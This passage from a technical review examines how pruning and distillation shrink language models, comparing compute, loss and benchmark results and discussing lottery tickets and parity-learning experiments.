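Small differences in the table mean little. The limited number of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.4 points, and Xu and colleagues trained each model only once. They also seem to have scored one benchmark, OpenBookQA, in two different ways. The width-pruned shape trained on 250 billion tokens scores 42.6% on it in one of their tables and 31.0% in another, and the results for FLAP and Sheared LLaMA seem to use the method that gives lower scores. On the other seven benchmarks, Sheared LLaMA's lead over training from scratch nearly disappears, but FLAP averages 72.0%, the same as unstructured Wanda. One set of yes-or-no questions raises FLAP's average a lot, but FLAP also has lower perplexity than any sparse model. How a method chooses what to remove therefore seems to matter at least as much as how small the removed pieces are.

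Xu and colleagues suggest that sparse pruning keeps its lead partly because the pruned network inherits its weight values and partly because sparse networks are hard to train from random weights, an idea connected with the lottery ticket hypothesis. The inherited values are a better explanation, since the sparse networks that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch did about as well as dense ones with the same number of nonzero weights.

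### Heavier pruning

The team also used Minitron's two methods to remove more of the parent. The next table shows how many points of accuracy the inherited weights added when both models trained on 50 billion tokens.

| Share removed | Layers left by depth pruning | Gain with depth pruning | Gain with width pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 of 32 | +3.7 | +6.4 |
| 62.5% | 8 | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| 75% | 4 | +0.7 | +5.0 |
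| 81.3% | 2 | −0.2 | +5.1 |

With depth pruning, the advantage shrinks as more of the model is removed and vanishes near 81%. *Small LLMs* concludes this about pruning in general, but with width pruning the gain in accuracy fell only slightly, and the gain in loss was 0.23 at both 50% and 81%. At 81%, depth pruning leaves two layers, and about two-thirds of the remaining parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. So small a part of the parent's processing is unlikely to still be useful.

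Removing so much at once may also make pruning look worse than it has to. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) cites a comparison in which pruning in one step worked better at low pruning ratios, but pruning in several steps, with retraining in between, worked better at high ones. Similarly, when Muralidharan and colleagues reduced their 15-billion-parameter model to 4 billion, pruning it to 8 billion first raised MMLU from 37.8% to 42.5%, although this comparison doesn't count the compute used to retrain the intermediate model.

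### Equal tokens are not equal compute

The comparison at 250 billion tokens favours pruning because most of the pruned model's tokens were used to train its larger parent, which takes more compute per token. Training the 8-billion-parameter parent on 200 billion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and retraining the pruned 4.5-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens takes another 1.35 × 10²¹, for a total of about 1.1 × 10²². Training the small model from scratch on 250 billion tokens takes about 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so pruning used about 60% more compute. With the same total compute as pruning, the small model could have trained from scratch on about 400 billion tokens.

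Xu and colleagues also trained the four structured shapes for longer, which allows a comparison at roughly equal compute. The table gives the loss on held-out text from DCLM-Baseline, with the parent's full training included in the compute.

| Training | Total FLOPs | Minitron depth | Minitron width | FLAP | Sheared LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch, 250 billion tokens | 0.7 × 10²² | 2.49 | 2.46 | 2.51 | 2.47 |
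| Pruned, retrained on 50 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 2.54 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.50 |
| Scratch, 500 billion tokens | 1.35 × 10²² | 2.47 | 2.44 | 2.49 | 2.45 |
| Pruned, retrained on 250 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 2.46 | 2.39 | 2.40 | 2.42 |
| Pruned, retrained on 500 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.43 | 2.35 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

After 50 billion tokens of retraining, three of the four pruning methods give a higher loss than a model trained from scratch with less compute. The fourth, FLAP, reaches a lower loss (2.47) than the model trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens, even though training that model took more compute.

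With longer retraining, the pruned models' lead over a scratch run with the same number of new tokens shrinks at first, as Xu and colleagues emphasize. For depth pruning, the lead in accuracy fell from 10.9 points at 10 billion tokens to 3.7 at 50 billion and 1.0 at 250 billion. But between 250 and 500 billion tokens, the lead in loss stopped shrinking for all four methods and even grew slightly. By then, doubling the text lowered the loss of scratch training by only 0.02. If the next doubling did the same, a scratch run of 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs would reach a loss of about 2.42 to 2.47, depending on the model's shape, while the pruned models reached 2.35 to 2.43.

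So pruning may save compute even when the developer has to train the parent model, if the small model then trains for a long time. This result is tentative because it relies on single runs and a short extrapolation, and benchmark scores support it less clearly. After 250 billion tokens of retraining, the two Minitron models scored slightly lower than models trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens, while FLAP and Sheared LLaMA scored higher than the from-scratch models. The experiments also didn't test distillation after pruning, which might help the structured methods but would require extra compute to run the teacher.

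### Zeros that save no time

The compute estimate above applies to structured pruning, which leaves smaller matrices. Pruning that instead sets scattered weights to zero usually saves no time on ordinary chips. These chips multiply matrices in large regular blocks, and multiplying by zero takes them as long as multiplying by any other number. To skip the zeros, they would first have to find them, which usually takes longer than the multiplications it avoids. On the Google TPUs that Xu and colleagues used, sparse models trained no faster than the parent. Halving the model made training 1.9 times as fast with depth pruning and 1.4 times as fast with width pruning.

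For sparse models on this hardware, equal tokens therefore mean equal compute. The pruned model and the model trained from scratch each take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs, because both process 250 billion tokens at the speed of an 8-billion-parameter model, so unstructured Wanda's small lead holds at equal compute. But the unpruned parent runs just as fast, and it had already scored 68.6% after its 200 billion tokens, slightly more than the best sparse model's 68.1%.

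The 2:4 pattern is meant to solve this problem. Some NVIDIA chips can store only the two nonzero weights in each group of four, with their positions, and skip the rest. The speedup can be modest. Xia and colleagues generated text on an NVIDIA A100, one passage at a time. A 7-billion-parameter model produced 37 tokens per second, the same model with 2:4 sparsity produced 42, and their dense 2.7-billion-parameter model produced 47.

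### A parent that someone else trained

Xu and colleagues also pruned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. If Meta trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, as it did Llama 3 8B, the training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs. That is over 500 times the compute needed to retrain the pruned model on 50 billion tokens.

A developer who downloads a parent model like this one needs far less compute to prune it than to train a small model from scratch. After width pruning and 50 billion tokens of retraining, the model had a loss of 2.39 and an average accuracy of 70.1%. A model of the same shape trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens had a loss of 2.44 and an accuracy of 68.5%. On the developer's own budget, the compute multiplier is more than 10 for width pruning and just under 5 for depth pruning.

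Most of Meta's compute was not needed for this benefit, at least as measured by loss. The team's own parent was trained on about 1/75 as much text, yet after width pruning and retraining on 500 billion tokens, the models from both parents reached a loss of 2.35. The loss comparison favours the team's parent, which was trained on the same kind of text as the test. The model from Meta's parent still scored higher on the benchmarks, 72.1% to 69.6%.

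## Which skills small distilled and pruned models keep

Models with the same loss can have different benchmark scores, as two of Xu and colleagues' pruned models did. A small model can also match a larger one's average score and still lack one of its skills. Factual recall declines most when a model shrinks. Reasoning skills decline less, though small student models often apply them less reliably to unfamiliar problems.

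### What an average hides

Loss is an average over all tokens, and some tokens matter more than others. Suppose a tenth of the tokens in a text repeat something that came earlier, and a model gives the correct token a probability of 95% on each of them. If that probability drops to 78%, the loss on those tokens rises by 0.2. The overall loss stays the same if the average loss on the other tokens falls by only 0.022. But a model sampling from these probabilities now copies a ten-token string correctly 8% of the time, down from 60%.

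Benchmark averages can hide similar trade-offs, as when text chosen to match ten benchmarks improved those scores but lowered scores on arithmetic and logic.

### Many attempts and copying from the prompt

In *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2026) found a similar trade-off in distillation. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 125 billion tokens, with and without Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher, and let each model try every test problem several times. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models scored similarly on the first attempt, but within 16 attempts the distilled model solved 27% of the problems and the ordinary one 23%. The distilled model's result matched that of an ordinary model trained on twice as much text.

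The teacher had learned from far more text than either small model, which could explain the gain. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained their own 8-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens and trained the small models on the same tokens. The distilled model still solved more problems within 16 attempts than the other small model, both on GSM8K and on a set of short programming tasks.

The distilled model did worse, however, on two of three tests of using information in the prompt. These required finding a fact hidden in a long text and answering from a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. It stayed ahead on the third, ordinary reading comprehension. Goyal and colleagues describe the weakness as one of in-context learning. That term usually includes picking up a new task from examples in the prompt, but their tests measure only finding and reusing information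 that the prompt contains.

### The bigram model

Goyal and colleagues explain both effects with a bigram model, in which the next token depends only on the current one. The model is a table with a row for each of its $k$ tokens, and each row lists the probabilities of the next token. Some rows put almost all their probability on one token, as in the continuation of "2 + 3 =", while others spread it over many, as in "I work at".

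A perfect teacher gives the student a whole row the first time the student meets that row's token. Meeting all $k$ tokens at least once takes about $k\ln k$ random draws. An ordinary student sees only one continuation at a time and has to estimate the probabilities by counting. If $p$ different tokens can follow, the number of examples it needs is roughly

$$S_{\text{ordinary}}\approx\frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}\,S_{\text{distilled}},$$

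where $\varepsilon$ is the error it can tolerate in a row. With 100 possible continuations and an error of 0.1, that is 10,000 times as many. If only one token can follow, the ordinary student also learns the row from a single example, so the teacher has nothing to add.

Goyal and colleagues represent copying with a trigger token. The same token always follows the trigger within a sequence, but that token changes from sequence to sequence, so the student can't store the answer in a row and has to look back at what followed the trigger earlier. Transformers do this with induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Real text provides an exact target for this skill. An imperfect teacher puts some probability on wrong tokens, which slowed the learning of such rows in the experiments.

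This explanation suggests ignoring the teacher on the tokens where it is most certain. When Goyal and colleagues did this for the most certain 15% of tokens, the student regained part of its lost performance on both tests and did no worse on standard benchmarks. Raising the share to 30% did not improve the test results further and lowered the benchmark scores.

A second small example explains the gain over many attempts. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one correct 60% of the time and the other 40%. A model that always gives the likelier answer succeeds 60% of the time, however often it tries. A model that chooses between them at random succeeds 50% of the time on the first attempt, but 75% within two attempts and almost always within 16. Variety helps only if it covers answers that might be right, so a model that divides its attempts between the likelier answer and one that is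 never right can't get above 60%.

If the first answer is correct with probability $p$, the best share of $k$ attempts to spend on it is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{r^{1/(k-1)}}{1+r^{1/(k-1)}},\qquad r=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Goyal and colleagues conclude that success over many attempts requires accurate probabilities, which a teacher supplies. Their formula supports this conclusion best when there are few attempts. If an answer is correct 90% of the time, a model should ideally choose it 90% of the time with two attempts, but only 54% of the time with 16. With that many attempts, success depends mainly on identifying which answers are plausible.

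The benefit also depends on having a way to recognise the right attempt, such as running tests on a program. A user who requests only one answer gains little from variety among attempts. Reinforcement learning can use that variety too, because it rewards successful attempts.

### Learning to reason from worked solutions

Many developers fine-tune a small model on text written by a stronger model, rather than training it on the stronger model's probabilities. In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. Human raters liked the results, but the models improved little on tasks that the training answers didn't cover.

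Small models learned more than style from long worked solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. R1 gained much of its reasoning ability through reinforcement learning, in which it attempted problems and received rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 examples generated with R1.

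DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B directly by reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps, to test whether a small model could do as well without R1's solutions. That model solved 47.0% of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while the same model trained on R1's solutions solved 72.6%. On a set of programming problems, the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, where the scores were 91.6% and 94.3%.

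The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, but it shows that a network of this size can hold more reasoning skill than DeepSeek's direct training produced.

How much of that skill a smaller student keeps depends on the task. The first three columns of scores come from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a comparison by the research group Epoch AI. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The last column gives accuracy on 144 short stories that call for common-sense judgements about cause and effect, from *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* by Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026).

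| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Everyday causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 88.9 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 77.8 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 75.0 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 47.2 |

The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH-500 but little more than a third of R1's score on AIME, and it does not score far above chance on GPQA. The two smallest students differ from the others in starting model as well as size, because both began as versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics. That probably helped them on MATH-500 and may have hurt them on questions about everyday causes.

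The compute multiplier varies just as widely. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary Qwen2.5 model would need several times more pretraining compute to match the models distilled from R1 on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times more to match them on MATH. Quoting only the MATH figure would greatly overstate how much pretraining compute distillation can replace.

Hu and colleagues also compared all six students, including two built on Llama, with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same sizes. Average accuracy on syllogisms was 83.9% for the ordinary models and 96.4% for the students. On everyday causes it rose only from 64.8% to 67.1%, and it would have fallen slightly without the smallest student.

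### Small students and long solutions

Very small models can learn poorly from long solutions. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One set of solutions was short and direct, while the other was long and included reconsidered steps and checks. They averaged each fine-tuned model's scores on five mathematics tests.

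| Qwen2.5 student | Short solutions | Long solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 19.5 | 14.8 | −4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | −7.1 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | +1.7 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | +4.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | +13.7 |

Llama students showed the same reversal between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen student also learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one, a result similar to the capacity gap in pretraining.

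Small models can still learn long solutions. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 83.9% on MATH-500 after training on about a hundred times as many examples. It had also already been trained on mathematics, and Li and colleagues found that long solutions were much less of a problem for a specialised 1.5-billion-parameter model than for a general one. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones also helped, giving the 3-billion-parameter student a score of 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

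Li and colleagues found that the tokens whose probabilities changed after training were mostly words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This resembles the imitation of style that Gudibande and colleagues described. But a 32-billion-parameter student gained far more from long solutions than from short ones, so for larger students these words probably came with useful habits, such as going back to check a step.

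Students are less good at matching the length of a solution to the difficulty of the problem. Hu and colleagues compared how many tokens models used on each problem with how long people took to solve it. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 0.34 for R1's students. They argue that distillation multiplies the length of a model's reasoning by about 2.4 regardless of difficulty. However, they derived that factor from averages that combine length with accuracy, so it can't establish what happens on individual problems. Still, a student that writes long solutions to easy problems uses up some of the compute that its small size saves.

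### Unfamiliar problems

Work from 2026 suggests that small distilled models often struggle with problems that differ from those they were trained on. *MIND* (2026) reports that ordinary training on worked solutions often made models such as a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen worse at tasks that differed slightly from those in training. In *Probing to Refine* (2026), distilled models had more trouble generalising than their teachers. They often failed when a problem they could solve was reversed, as when 5 − 2 = 3 becomes 3 + 2 = 5.

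Both papers propose a better training method and use ordinary distillation as the baseline. The second also compares small students with much larger teachers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports a better outcome from a more controlled experiment. Tang and Yang used a student and teacher of the same size, and chose artificial tasks so that they would know exactly what each model had learned. A "fact" was a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits, which a model can only memorize. A "skill" was combining seven such lookups in a branching order, when the student had previously learned only to combine them in a chain. The student wrote its own solutions, and the teacher supplied probabilities for each token.

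Averaged over four models, students that learned from a teacher with the branching skill solved 79% of problems whose structures neither teacher nor student had seen in training. Students without such a teacher solved under 1%. Training on the student's own attempts may be part of the reason, since it lets the teacher correct the mistakes the student makes. Tang and Yang found that this kind of training mainly improved the ability to carry out several steps in a row.

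### Facts that don't transfer

The same students learned few facts. After training with a teacher that knew five additional tables, they correctly answered 13% of questions that needed one lookup in those tables and 0.5% of questions that chained several lookups together. The students were large enough to store the tables, since the teacher had stored them in a network of the same size.

The cause was largely the way Tang and Yang measured the distance between the two models. If $p$ is the teacher's distribution over tokens and $q$ the student's, the two usual measures are

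$$D_{\text{reverse}}=\sum_a q_a\log\frac{q_a}{p_a},\qquad D_{\text{forward}}=\sum_a p_a\log\frac{p_a}{q_a}.$$

The reverse version weights each token by the probability the student assigns to it. A token that the student gives almost no probability therefore has almost no influence, even if the teacher gives it a very high probability, and missing facts often depend on such tokens. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward version, the students learned many more of the facts. The standard distillation loss is equivalent to the forward version, so this weakness is specific to one popular distillation method.

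The pattern also appeared outside the artificial tasks. With the reverse version, student models improved by 6.5 points on competition mathematics but did not improve on questions about recent facts.

Even with the right loss, a small model can store only a limited amount of information. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people with random birth dates, universities and employers, so they could calculate how many bits of information the text contained. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model about a fifth of that. Morris and colleagues later measured a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per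 parameter, for memorizing random strings. Better data or a teacher can change which facts a small model stores, but not how many parameters it has to store them.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 90.0% on MATH-500, close to the 96.4% of the full o1. On SimpleQA, a test of little-known facts, it scored 7.0% and o1 scored 47.0%. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it takes to be distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall.

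Pruning also damages factual recall first. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found that removing more than 30% of a model's weights clearly reduced its recall of facts from pretraining. Models that had lost 60 to 70% could still use information in the prompt almost as well as before. Smaller models trained from scratch showed a similar pattern, so the loss seems to come from having fewer parameters rather than from pruning itself.

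A developer can add facts the model lacks to the prompt, for example with a search engine. The model then has to find and copy the right information, a skill that distilled pretraining weakened in Goyal and colleagues' tests. A small model built for this use may need ordinary training on the tokens where its teacher is most certain.

### What the open-weight gap can measure

People sometimes judge distillation by how closely open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, follow the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the delay from one index of benchmark scores. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

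How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on the skill and the test. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months on its own general index between January and May 2026. In cybersecurity, Lee and Barry found a longer delay for the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months for slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the shorter estimates may overstate how broadly open models have caught up.

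None of these delays measures the effect of distillation alone. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, but these companies also do their own research, copy published methods and spend heavily on compute. Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's outputs reduces the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. Raschka notes that the true delays may also be longer, because closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

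The gap is an even weaker guide to what small models can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), more than four times as many as R1 and 2,000 times as many as R1's smallest student, so it has ample room for the facts that small students lose.

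## Solutions a small network can hold but training does not find

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student learned more from R1's solutions than the same starting model did from direct reinforcement learning, so it had room for skill that direct training didn't produce. Some researchers generalise from cases like this to an argument about why size helps at all:

1. Distillation or pruning can move a large network's ability into a small one.
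2. The same small network does worse when it trains directly on the same data.
3. So the small network had room for the ability, and what it lacked was a way to find it.

If the argument is right, much of a large model's size is needed only during training, and a better training method could make it unnecessary. *Neural Net Sparsity*, an online bibliography of compression research, gives a strong version of the argument's second step, stating that small compressed networks "typically cannot be trained from scratch".

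Successful compression proves that a network with the student's architecture can compute the function, because the student's weights do so. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that no such network can, since the student's training may have gone wrong.

The second step is weaker because a small network may do worse for other reasons, such as needing more training time or having data with too little information to determine the right answer. Training error helps to separate these cases. If the network fits its training data but fails on new examples, training has found a solution, but the wrong one. If the network doesn't fit even the training data, although another set of weights would, training has failed to find a solution.

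### A shallow network with a deep teacher

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) made the argument explicitly. They used TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech in which a network must identify the sound in each short slice. Their teacher was an ensemble of nine convolutional networks, and each student had one hidden layer of nonlinear units. The students learned to reproduce the teacher's logits on the same 1.1 million slices, without seeing the labels.

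| Network | Parameters | Learned from | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 12 million | Labels | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer | 12 million | Teacher | 21.6% |
| Three hidden layers | 12 million | Labels | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer | 180 million | Labels | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer | 180 million | Teacher | 20.0% |
| Ensemble (the teacher) | 125 million | Labels | 18.5% |

Trained with a teacher, the small shallow network did as well as a deeper one of the same size. Without a teacher, it was 1.5 points worse, and making it 15 times larger didn't help. But the small student stayed three points behind its teacher, so it learned only part of what the teacher could do.

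The teacher may help the shallow network without doing much to improve the search for a solution. Ba and Caruana report that shallow networks trained on the labels began to overfit before they had learned an accurate function, and suggest that the teacher corrected some mislabelled slices. Both points suggest that the networks trained on labels lacked good information. Ba and Caruana also expected better regularization to close some of the gap.

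Their experiments on CIFAR-10 images are less informative about size, because the students had far more parameters than the teacher and learned from a million additional images. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) notes that the student was several points less accurate than the teacher even with 30 times as many parameters. It concludes from its own experiments that image networks need several convolutional layers to be accurate, even when they learn from a teacher.

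### Lottery tickets

Pruning offers a more controlled test, because a researcher can keep a network's connections and change only its starting weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this procedure:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a share of the weights, usually about 20%, choosing those closest to zero after training.
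4. Return each remaining weight to its saved starting value and train the smaller network alone.

Each repetition of steps 2 to 4 makes the network sparser. If the sparser network matches the original's accuracy in no more training steps, Frankle and Carbin call it a winning ticket. They hypothesize that every large, randomly initialized network contains one.

The first test used a network with 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and a ticket with only 3.6% did about as well as the full network. When the 21% ticket kept its connections but started from new random weights, it learned 2.5 times more slowly and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. It still fitted its training data perfectly in the end, so it had found a solution that generalised less well.

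Frankle and Carbin also offered a conjecture, which they labelled untested, that larger networks train more easily because they contain more possible subnetworks and so are more likely to contain one with lucky initial weights.

The original procedure, which resets a pruned network to its starting weights, failed on larger image networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found that a pruned ResNet-50 reset this way was 2.4 points less accurate than the full network and only 0.3 points more accurate than the same connections with new random weights. The procedure worked once they rewound the weights to their values from early in training. The rewinding point was 0.8% of the way through training for ResNet-20, a much smaller network, and 5.5% for ResNet-50.

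To find out what changes in that early period, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same point, with the data in different random orders. They then measured the error of networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the two results. When copies of the larger networks separated at the very start, the error halfway along the line was close to that of random guessing, so the copies had reached different solutions. When they separated later, the error barely rose along the line. Very sparse networks matched the full network's accuracy only if they started after this change.

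Rewinding provides better evidence that training can miss solutions a small network can hold. The sparse versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 couldn't fit the training data completely when trained from their original starting weights, but they could when trained from the rewound weights. The number of weights and the data were the same in both cases, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the procedure chose the connections separately for each starting point, so some of the gain may come from better connections.

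The result also weakens the claim that tickets succeed because of lucky initial weights. In the larger networks, the useful starting weights came from training the full network for a while. The choice of which connections to keep also depends on the full network's trained weights. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, found that retrained tickets return to the same regions of weight space, and concluded that nobody could have found the existing tickets without first training the dense network. Tickets therefore save little training compute unless someone reuses them. Finding the 3.6% ticket, for example, took about 15 rounds of training.

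### Training large and pruning hard

In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) asked whether a developer who needs a small language model should start with a large one. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, with 3 to 24 layers. Every version trained for about 11.6 days, so the larger ones took fewer steps. They then fine-tuned each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and removed 15% of its weights at a time, fine-tuning it briefly between removals.

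For most numbers of remaining weights, large networks that had lost many weights were more accurate than small ones that had lost few. This comparison includes the time spent training the large model, which many claims about pruning leave out. Li and colleagues found that larger models lowered their loss faster even in wall-clock time, up to a point, and that pruning changed their weights less on average. The larger models' advantage depended on having plenty of text. With 5% of the data, a 24-layer model trained no faster than a 12-layer one, and with 1% the largest models overfitted and did worse.

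The paper links the result to lottery tickets, observing that the smallest subnetwork that reaches a given accuracy shrinks as the model grows. However, its experiment doesn't establish the second step of the argument, because a pruned 24-layer network and a dense 6-layer network have different architectures, even if they have the same number of nonzero weights.

The same problem affects larger models. An 8-billion-parameter network with half its weights set to zero keeps all its layers and its full width. Recording which half remains takes about 8 billion bits, as many as 4 billion weights can store at 2 bits each. The pruned network should be compared with the same sparse network trained from random weights. Xu and colleagues made this comparison and found that training the randomly initialized network for longer nearly closed the gap.

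### Parity

A simple puzzle separates holding a solution from finding it more cleanly than any of these experiments. Suppose 100 switches are connected to a light bulb, but only six of them work, and flipping any of the six turns the bulb on or off. A network sees random settings of all 100 switches and has to predict the state of the bulb. If each switch $x_i$ is +1 or −1 and $S$ is the set of working switches, the answer is the parity

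$$y=\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

A very small network can represent this function. With three working switches, let $s=x_1+x_2+x_3$. Three neurons and a constant are enough:

$$f(s)=-1+(s+3)_+-2(s+1)_++2(s-1)_+,$$

where the subscript plus turns negative values into zero. For the four possible sums, −3, −1, 1 and 3, this gives −1, 1, −1 and 1, which is always the product of the switches. In general, $k$ working switches need only $k$ neurons of this kind.

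Finding the switches is much harder. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six from 100. Each label supplies at most one bit, so about 30 examples contain enough information to identify the right set. But a network that uses only five of the six still predicts no better than chance, so a partly correct solution doesn't lower the loss. Part of the difficulty comes from gradient descent, since Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the switches quickly if the labels contain no errors.

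*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains how gradient descent solves the puzzle. In the case it analyses, the average gradient is slightly larger for the weights on working switches. With $n$ switches, the difference is only about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so telling it apart from noise takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples. The weights on working switches grow slowly while the loss stays flat, and then the loss drops suddenly.

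Small networks can make this search too. Barak and colleagues trained networks with the minimum of $k$ neurons on puzzles with up to 30 switches, two to four of them working. With a suitable learning rate and batches of at least 16 examples, at least a fifth of the runs found the exact solution within 100,000 steps, though some got stuck.

### Does width speed up the search?

A popular explanation for the advantage of large networks is that they try many random starts at once. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, support it for training on a fixed dataset. They begin with a lower limit on the resources that gradient descent needs when its gradients are noisy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is

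$$r\,T\,m\;\gtrsim\;\tfrac12\,\delta\binom{n}{k},$$

where $r$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of steps, $m$ the number of examples behind each gradient and $\delta$ the chance of success. Below this limit, there is some set of switches that training will probably miss. A developer can therefore make up for a small network with more time, more data or more luck. If each step uses all $m$ examples, the left side is also proportional to the total compute, so the limit gives large networks no discount on the search.

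In their theory, width helps because some neurons start with the right connections by chance. If each neuron starts out connected to a random 50 of the 100 switches, about one in 75 will be connected to all six working switches. Such a neuron needs roughly 1/32 as many examples to pick out those six as a neuron connected to everything, and a wide network is likely to contain several of them. In experiments with 10 to 100,000 neurons, Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps. Networks with ordinary starting weights showed the same pattern, although the theory doesn't cover them.

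Width helped much less when networks had a constant supply of fresh examples. Barak and colleagues trained networks with up to 3 million neurons on puzzles with three working switches, and the number of steps levelled off as width grew. Extra width mainly reduced the number of extremely slow runs. In a separate test of a million runs, none finished far ahead of the rest, whereas some would have if training worked by random guessing. The idea of many parallel starts therefore explains success with scarce data better than speed in general. It may still matter for harder puzzles, since later experiments with six working switches found that wider networks learned faster from fresh examples.

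### Learning from an unfinished teacher

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported those later experiments in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*. They trained a teacher with 50,000 neurons and a student with 100 on the puzzle with six working switches out of 100. The teacher did no better than chance for about 9.7 million steps, then learned the answer over the next million.

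A finished teacher adds nothing here, because its outputs are the same as the labels. But during the sudden improvement, the teacher's outputs depended partly on each of the six switches individually, and a student can easily learn that dependence one switch at a time. Panigrahi and colleagues trained each student on one saved copy of the teacher for a million steps and then on the finished teacher. The student reached perfect accuracy with the copy from the middle of the improvement, at 10.2 million steps, but not with copies from the beginning or the end.

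The experiments kept the teacher's answers close to plain yes or no, so softer targets can't explain the gain. A version of the result has also been proved for simplified training. With the intermediate copy, the number of examples needed grows roughly as the square of $n$, the total number of switches. Learning from labels alone requires at least $n^{k-1}$ examples, where $k$ is the number of working switches. With six working switches, doubling $n$ multiplies the number of examples needed with the intermediate copy by about four, and the minimum for labels alone by 32.

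Intermediate versions of a teacher also help students on tasks other than parity. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained a model on an artificial grammar, the best intermediate teacher was one that still relied heavily on neighbouring words. Students learning to fill in missing words in Wikipedia and books also did better with intermediate teachers. A developer who downloads only a finished model doesn't have these earlier versions.

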